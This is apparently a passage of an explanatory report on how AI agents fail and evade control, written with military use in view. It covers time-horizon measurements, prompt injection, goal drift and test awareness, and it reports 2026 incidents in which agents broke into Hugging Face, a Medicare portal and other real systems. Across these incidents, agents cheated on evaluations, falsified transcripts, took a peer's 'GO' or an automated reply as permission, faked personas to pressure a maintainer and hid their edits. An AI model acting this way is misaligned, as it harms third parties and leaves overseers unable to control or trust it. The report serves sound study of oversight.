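It is also difficult to show that compounding caused a particular failure. *Less Is More* (2026) tested chatbots that answer questions about software code. A tool-using agent matched the correct result in 25% of trials, against 58% for a rival method. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and 90% accuracy per step would give roughly 59% success over that many steps. The paper considers compounding a plausible explanation but did not isolate it experimentally. Some failures did not look like compounding, because the agent kept gathering context and never settled on an answer.

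### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has published the best-known measurements of how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It estimates how long skilled people need for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, mostly by timing them. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the task length at which it predicts an 80% success rate.

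METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour time horizon does not mean an agent can safely work alone for two hours, because the horizon measures a task's difficulty for people.

Requiring higher reliability shortens the time horizon a lot. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 gave a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. If GPT-5 failed at a constant rate per minute of task, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. One explanation for the difference is that some tasks are much harder for the model than others of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so running it again would not help with the latter.

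The horizon estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted. METR (2026) reported in March that reasonable alternative methods would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to GPT-5, its 50% horizon would be about 89 minutes and its 80% horizon about 50 minutes.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the model's 80% horizon from that chart as about four hours. METR warned at the time that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours,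 with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task lengths double roughly every 3.6 months. The results on judgment were weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

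Cheating also complicates the measurements. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

A commander would want to know the 99% horizon, but METR does not publish one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and the result would be more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, but a commander cannot work out their current length from that rate.

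Military missions also differ from the tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that its original tasks involved no other agents and rarely punished mistakes. In war, other agents are involved and mistakes are punished, so METR's time horizons probably overstate what the same models could do on a mission of similar length.

Evidence from real work supports this, though it also shows rapid progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of such tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about nine minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after adjusting the latter for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. These horizons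 are shorter than METR's partly because METR times people who are new to a task, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### How a group of agents can stop responding

Cascade severance can begin with one compromised agent. Its odd behaviour makes nearby agents more defensive and harder to correct. Their defensive behaviour then looks odd to other agents, which become defensive in turn. Each agent may be responding sensibly to what it can observe.

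Suppose four drones, A, B, C and D, fly in a line. Normally each one obeys the operator at once. If a drone sees the one ahead behave strangely, it becomes guarded, which means it pulls away, stops confirming orders for other drones, and obeys a new order only if two unguarded drones confirm it. Engineers might choose this rule to stop an enemy from taking over the whole group with forged orders.

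| Stage | What happens | Drones that would obey a recall order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A accepts false data, leaves the line and stops confirming orders | B, C and D |
| 1 | B sees A leave and becomes guarded, but C and D can confirm its orders | B, C and D |
| 2 | C sees B pull away and becomes guarded, so only D can confirm orders | D |
| 3 | D sees C pull away and becomes guarded | None |

An operator who checked at stage 1 would find that three of the four drones still responded and might conclude that only A had a problem. By stage 2, she would control only D. Repairing A after stage 3 would not restore control of the others, because A could supply only one of the two confirmations each guarded drone needs.

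The loop depends on the rule, and would stop early if guarded drones kept confirming orders or did not alarm their neighbours. Sahoo suggests that agents report a strange neighbour to the operator instead of raising their own defences.

His account is theoretical. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident suggests that agents can draw one another into behaviour their operator did not want, but it isn't evidence that mutual suspicion can cut an operator off.

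### What older automation already shows

Sahoo writes that the capabilities of AI agents create failures with "no analogue in traditional military automation". He qualifies this in his summary table, which lists a limited analogue for commitment irreversibility, a partial one for state divergence and none for cascade severance. Civilian automation has close precedents for the first two and a partial one for the third.

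In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of stock orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. No single order was large enough to do that much damage. American regulators later faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls on its total exposure. Granting an AI agent permission for each call separately has the same weakness.

A cap on total exposure works in finance because every trade can be valued in money. A drone's new route, a shared track and an active radar have no common unit, so a military agent's total exposure is much harder to calculate.

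Pilots have long dealt with a form of state divergence called mode confusion, in which the crew believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. In 1992, an Air Inter airliner crashed near Strasbourg and killed 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode in which the same entry set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

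At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had signalled it to close. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, which made the problem harder to find. Automation has also misled military crews, as when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

An autopilot has a fixed set of modes, so designers can label each one and train pilots to recognise it. A language-model agent's state includes beliefs, plans and commitments that no designer listed in advance. The operator can at least ask the agent to explain itself, which is not possible with most older machines, but the operator needs to check the answer.

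The closest precedent for cascade severance is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A program began selling 75,000 stock-index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, without regard to price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Each program followed its own rules, and together they drove prices down within minutes. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

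The flash crash shows that a loop among machines can get out of hand without language models, even when the programs keep obeying their owners. Language-model agents could make such a loop harder to predict, because they may react to what they infer about another agent's intentions as well as to a price or a sensor reading. If every agent runs on the same model, one misleading message might fool them all. The exchange could stop the crash because every trade passed through it, but drones that communicate directly with one another may have no such central point.

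## How often do agents fail in these ways when tested?

Most published failure rates for AI agents come from civilian tasks such as writing code, trading shares and handling email. The rates vary widely even for a single kind of failure, depending heavily on the model and on how hard the testers tried to provoke one. In tests of prompt injection, for example, attacks succeeded between about 0.2% and 81% of the time.

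### Orders that arrive in pieces

A commander often gives an order and fills in the details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested how language models cope with this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks only when the boy will be ready, then gives the numbers over several later messages. Another language model played the user.

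Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% when instructions came one piece at a time. Every model got worse on every task. When the same pieces arrived together in a single list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the drop. On the task closest to an agent's tool use, turning a request into the right software commands, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 98% to 36% and GPT-4.1 from 95% to 63%.

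The models tended to guess the missing details, give a full answer too early, and keep relying on that answer after they had learned more. This resembles interpretive divergence followed by correction absorption. The models also became less consistent. Their best runs got only 16% worse on average, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. An agent that handled an order given in pieces well in one exercise could therefore fail at the same order in the next.

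Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating the earlier pieces. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, with every message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, with a full restatement at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The final restatement recovered about half of the loss, but in a real conversation nobody knows which message will be the last. An operator might do better to start a new session with the complete amended order, although the agent would then lose whatever it had learned during the mission.

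All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better. However, the test included two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they deteriorated about as much as the rest. The models were not warned that more details were coming, and a military developer could easily add such a warning. But every conversation eventually gave the model all the information it needed, while many real orders leave some of it out.

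### Drift from the original goal

An agent can also start with the right goal and gradually abandon it. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured this goal drift in a simulated trading firm. Four models each managed a portfolio with one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. Emails and news reports then put pressure on the agent to make a profit, but none told it to change its goal. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget it invests in line with that goal. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

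When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift in every model. The stronger wording worked less well when the agent had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs. Agents drifted more by keeping shares left over from the temporary goal than by buying the wrong ones. A military agent with this weakness might start a new task correctly but leave some of its drones on the old one.

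Newer models largely pass the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other recent models. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini after a run in which the older model had drifted. Several of the newer models continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. The takeover test used a single GPT-4o-mini run, so it can't show how often models would inherit drift. But similar handovers seem likely in military use, where a small model on a drone might pass its log to a larger model at headquarters.

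Some of the apparent drift came from misreading the prompt, one version of which did not make clear that the agent's budget included the shares it already held. GPT-5-mini often fell short of its goal under that version, but met it consistently once Menon and colleagues stated the rule explicitly.

A model that does well on one test may also do badly on another. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following its main instructions when a later message contradicted them, but it drifted easily after the takeover. Results from a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of a takeover varies a lot with the setting, so the trading scores are a poor guide to drift on a battlefield. On resistance to correction, Menon and colleagues found that some recent models adopt a replacement goal at once, while others keep pursuing the old one.

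### Planted instructions

AgentDojo, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is the usual starting point for measuring prompt injection. It gives an agent 97 tasks, such as managing email or a bank account, and plants hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. Attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agents of that year, and 8% when a separate program screened for them.

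A low attack success rate can simply mean the attacks were weak. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet based on AgentDojo. New attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

Attacks succeed far less often against newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks planted in outside content, up from 96.23% previously. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 18 attempts at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. But an enemy could easily plant 330 messages. OpenAI also uses the same automated approach to train the model against attacks and to test it, so a foreign intelligence service may find attacks that neither covered.

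A model that resists hijacking can still run inside vulnerable software. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's testers combined ordinary security flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a hijacking of the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites.

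### Groups of agents

Cemri and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), studied how groups of language-model agents fail across seven popular software frameworks and more than 200 tasks. Human annotators sorted the failures into 14 types and agreed closely with one another. About 42% of the failures came from poor specification or design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% came from breakdowns between agents, such as lost information or conflicting assumptions. The rest came from weak checking or stopping at the wrong time.

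These are shares of the observed failures, so they don't measure how often a group fails. They do suggest that people cause many of the problems when they set the group up. A commander could prevent some of them by deciding in advance which agent does what and what counts as finishing the job. But Cemri and colleagues found that simple changes to the prompts were not enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also quotes their conclusion that better models will be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy".

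One way to avoid coordination failures is to use a single agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which one agent, given the same tools and information, often matched or beat a group at much lower cost. A single agent could suit a planning staff, but it is less practical for drones that are far apart and may lose contact with one another.

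The same paper cites research that found that when agents debate an answer, pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. Adding agents to check one another can therefore backfire. If seven of eight drones accepted a false target and the group then discussed it, the eighth might give up a correct reading.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures, which could help monitoring software catch them early. It also warns that developers could make an unreliable system look trustworthy by adding superficial monitoring. This research on groups of agents bears only indirectly on cascade severance. A direct test would need agents that can grow wary of one another and an operator who tries to recall them.

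### Actions outside the agent's authority

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whether OpenAI's models stay within their authority. The models took part in a simulated security exercise, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

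AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so ambiguous instructions do not explain every case. According to Eastern Eye, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, but the two older models never did. Astra got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requiring an agent to ask first therefore offers little protection unless other software blocks the action until an authorised person answers.

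In OpenAI's own tests, the models ranked in the opposite order. The table adds two of these tests, as reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: exceeded its authorised target | 48% | 0% |
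| OpenAI: flagged for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 0.13% (73 flags) | 0.06% (34 flags) |

The tests measure different things. AISI counted only completed attacks, so a weaker model might try an attack, fail and not be counted. AISI also used earlier incidents to find situations in which a model might misbehave, so its 29.2% is a poor guide to how often models misbehave in ordinary work. The 0.06% is a better guide, but it covers only what OpenAI's monitoring caught. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so flags may have dropped partly because misbehaviour was harder to detect.

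Even a rate of 0.06% could matter to an armed force. If it gave its agents 10,000 such tasks a day, it would expect about six serious flags daily.

OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It had also become less likely to slack off on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Armed forces would face the same trade-off, because they want an agent that keeps working when its radio link fails but stays within its orders.

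### Models that recognise a test

AISI called simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results, since the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were simulated. Such signs are hard to remove. In April 2026, AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out that it was running at AISI, identified one of the human operators, and inferred when AISI had done some of its research.

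A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in the field, or may take risks because nobody can get hurt, so its awareness could bias the results in either direction. Armed forces also design exercises to resemble operations, so an agent that had learned to recognise exercises might mistake a real mission for one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Zvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, while the two performed similarly on most alignment tests. Zvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. His argument would hold if awareness makes models look safer than they are, which is plausible but hard to prove. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra support his concern to some extent. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring,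 it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. However, these results show what the model can do when testers push it, not how often it does so unprompted.

The test environment can also have flaws. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router gave the models an easier way in than AISI intended. The network also had no human defenders who might have noticed the intrusion. AISI had already found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations by July. A high score may therefore show that a model found a fault in the test. This still matters for control because an agent that finds unplanned routes to its objective may also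 find routes around its safeguards.

### Wargames and questions about the law of war

Wargames test a model's judgment about the use of force more directly. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks. The models could choose from 27 actions, ranging from waiting to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated in some games, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

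Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on overall strategy but differed on many individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

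Newer models still escalate in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when a game had a deadline, so tests without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was.

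The 95% figure is not a forecast, because Payne's games began in a crisis between nuclear powers and a nuclear strike in them killed nobody. The games also had no human players, so they don't show whether people under the same rules would have done better. They are most relevant to commitment irreversibility, since each side's moves narrowed the other's options. But the models played national leaders, while most of the agents that armed forces have announced would do lower-level work, such as searching intelligence reports or suggesting targets.

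Other tests come closer to that work. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) contains 519 questions based on the American law of war manual, military ethics regulations and rules of engagement, which are orders that define when and how troops may use force. The benchmark measures how accurately a model answers and how often it refuses. Results varied substantially across the 21 commercial and open-source models tested, and the paper reports "systematic failures". A perfect score would show only that a model knows the rules. An agent could still break them during a mission, much as Astra sometimes recognised that a target was out of scope and attacked it anyway.

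*WARBENCH* (2026) tests leading commercial models in stressful military scenarios to expose blind spots about international law. The paper calls its test setting a "purely academic and completely desensitized environment". A model on a classified network may have different training, instructions, tools and data, any of which could raise or lower its failure rate. Outside researchers cannot measure the difference without access to the system.

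## What happened when agents exceeded their authority on real systems?

In four cases made public between July and September 2026, AI agents went beyond their instructions and acted against real systems or people. All four began as tests, three run by AI companies and one by a government institute. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks. The testers took between about three days and three months to notice that the agents had exceeded their instructions.

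### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The instructions allowed the agent to use only one specified weakness in each target. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but it had switched off some of the safeguards its public models have, to measure the agents' full ability.

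METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way. Agents stuck on these targets looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board that others soon found. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

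The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had the flags within hours, but believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking up solutions, although it also describes their reasoning about the scorer. Fortune (2026) quotes an employee who helped write Hugging Face's own technical account as saying, similarly, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

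Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR found that over 90% of 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. These agents expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first one continued, reasoning that "GO authorization arrived!", although its peer had no authority to give permission. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

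OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents then overloaded a shared service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI's repair of the service also erased the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident had not realized that agents were communicating with each other.

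Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. It reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity inside its network. The next day it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them.

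OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to stop the test. It began halting ExploitGym runs on 19 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything using the research model's family. It then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have stopped the June run if the alert had counted as severe. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do less well on unfamiliar behaviour.

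### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations in six of 141,006 runs.

The models had permission to attack fictional companies in a simulated network and retrieve a flag. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but did not limit where they could look. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the internet open. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

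- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. One piece of evidence it relied on was that the computers gave the year as 2026.
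- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the target was real and stopped by itself.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. Anthropic has since promised more continuous monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on its suppliers.

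Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been given false information about their surroundings. This explanation fits Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.7. Anthropic says Opus carried on because it mistook the real company for part of the exercise, but Anthropic reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. The newest model behaved best, which is encouraging, though Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three different situations.

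### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing AISI's technical report, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

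In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and some of them later used the accounts it had created, so the ten runs were not independent.

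The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour the team ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

Agents went out of bounds partly because AISI had set up some of the tasks incorrectly, which made this look like the only way to succeed. But they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is adding narrower internet permissions, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

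### The Medicare portal

In the fourth case, OpenAI asked an agent to find information about public spending on medicines in Australia. The request, made in June as part of an internal test, did not include an order to attack anything. The agent tried to get data from a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, but the portal blocked some of its requests. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent got around the restrictions on 18 June, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

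The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records. It also identified activity on several other Australian government websites. Officials were still investigating whether the agent had affected three more agencies.

Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI found it on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past behaviour. It notified Services Australia, which runs the portal, 30 days later by writing to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, and said the inquiry would also examine why the government's own systems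 had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

The delay also left Australia's cyber defenders uninformed. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face attack on 24 July, it did not know that an agent from the same company had entered the Medicare portal five weeks earlier. It learned of the breach on 15 September. The government has set up a taskforce to examine the breach, whether anyone committed a crime, and whether existing law is adequate for AI agents.

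### How the cases compare

| Case | Type of failure | Time until the tester noticed | Did the target notice? | Record used to reconstruct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents cheated on impossible tasks and adopted one another's goals | 8 days from the start of the attack, despite earlier warnings | Yes, within about 2 days | Agent transcripts, the message board and Hugging Face's own logs |
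| Anthropic | Models took real systems for simulated ones, or continued after recognising them as real | About 3 months for the earliest | No, in the two organisations reached | Test transcripts |
| AISI | Agents used methods that nobody had thought to forbid | Up to 3 days | Yes, a maintainer rejected the code | A network alert, then run transcripts |
| Medicare | Agent treated a refusal of access as an obstacle | 54 days | No | OpenAI's review of past model activity; few details are public |

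The testers usually had the evidence long before they looked at it. Anthropic took only about a day to find incidents that had been in its files since April. AISI noticed soonest because a tool was monitoring its network traffic, although that tool was not designed to supervise agents.

Even a detailed record can be hard to use. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, most of them extremely long. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

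Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and kept its logs separately from OpenAI. Investigators can use them to compare what an agent appears to have done with what happened to the target.

### What carries over to armed forces

None of the four cases involved a military agent. This is weak evidence that military agents stay within their authority, because an armed force could keep a similar incident classified.

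The cases also give no usable estimate of how often agents would exceed their authority. Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic found unauthorised access in about 0.004% of its own. AISI's figure is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but AISI counted failed attempts and had deliberately opened internet access. Neither set of runs resembles the daily work of a military headquarters.

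The strongest reason to expect fewer incidents in military use is that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off safeguards for the cyber tests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A staff officer using a commercial model with its safeguards intact therefore faces much less risk than OpenAI's testers did. A military cyber unit may not, because filters that block attacks would also block much of its work.

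Cyber units are the closest military parallel in other ways too, and some already use agents to attack networks. An agent with a lawful target could still take an unauthorised route to it, such as through a company in a neutral country. Because anyone could install Mythos 5's package, it harmed a security firm that the model had not detected. The agent in the Medicare case only had to look up figures, which suggests that clerical agents need monitoring too.

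Armed forces often keep sensitive systems on networks with no connection to the internet. Real isolation would have prevented much of the damage in these cases, but OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed that their agents had no internet access. A closed network also doesn't stop an agent from entering other systems inside it. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. On a military network, the other systems may hold intelligence reports or control weapons.

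Nobody was trying to deceive the agents in any of the four cases, but an enemy would in war. If an agent will accept "GO" from a stranger on a message board, an enemy who can write to a shared channel may be able to start an operation that no commander approved. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but a hostile government that found an American military agent in its networks would have little reason to believe that the agent had acted without orders. It might retaliate before anyone could explain.

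The cases provide less evidence about whether agents resist correction, because OpenAI and AISI ended the runs from outside and did not need the agents to obey an order to stop. A commander may not be able to do that if troops depend on what the agents are doing. The warning of 27 June is more directly relevant, because people saw part of the problem and judged that the work could continue. An officer would have a much stronger reason to do the same during an operation.

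Secrecy would make a similar military incident harder to investigate. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack partly because the victim had published an account and was willing to compare evidence. Anthropic looked for its own incidents because OpenAI had publicly disclosed what happened. An enemy whose network had been breached might not report it, and a military unit that discovered a failure might be unable to warn another unit, let alone an ally or the company that built the model.

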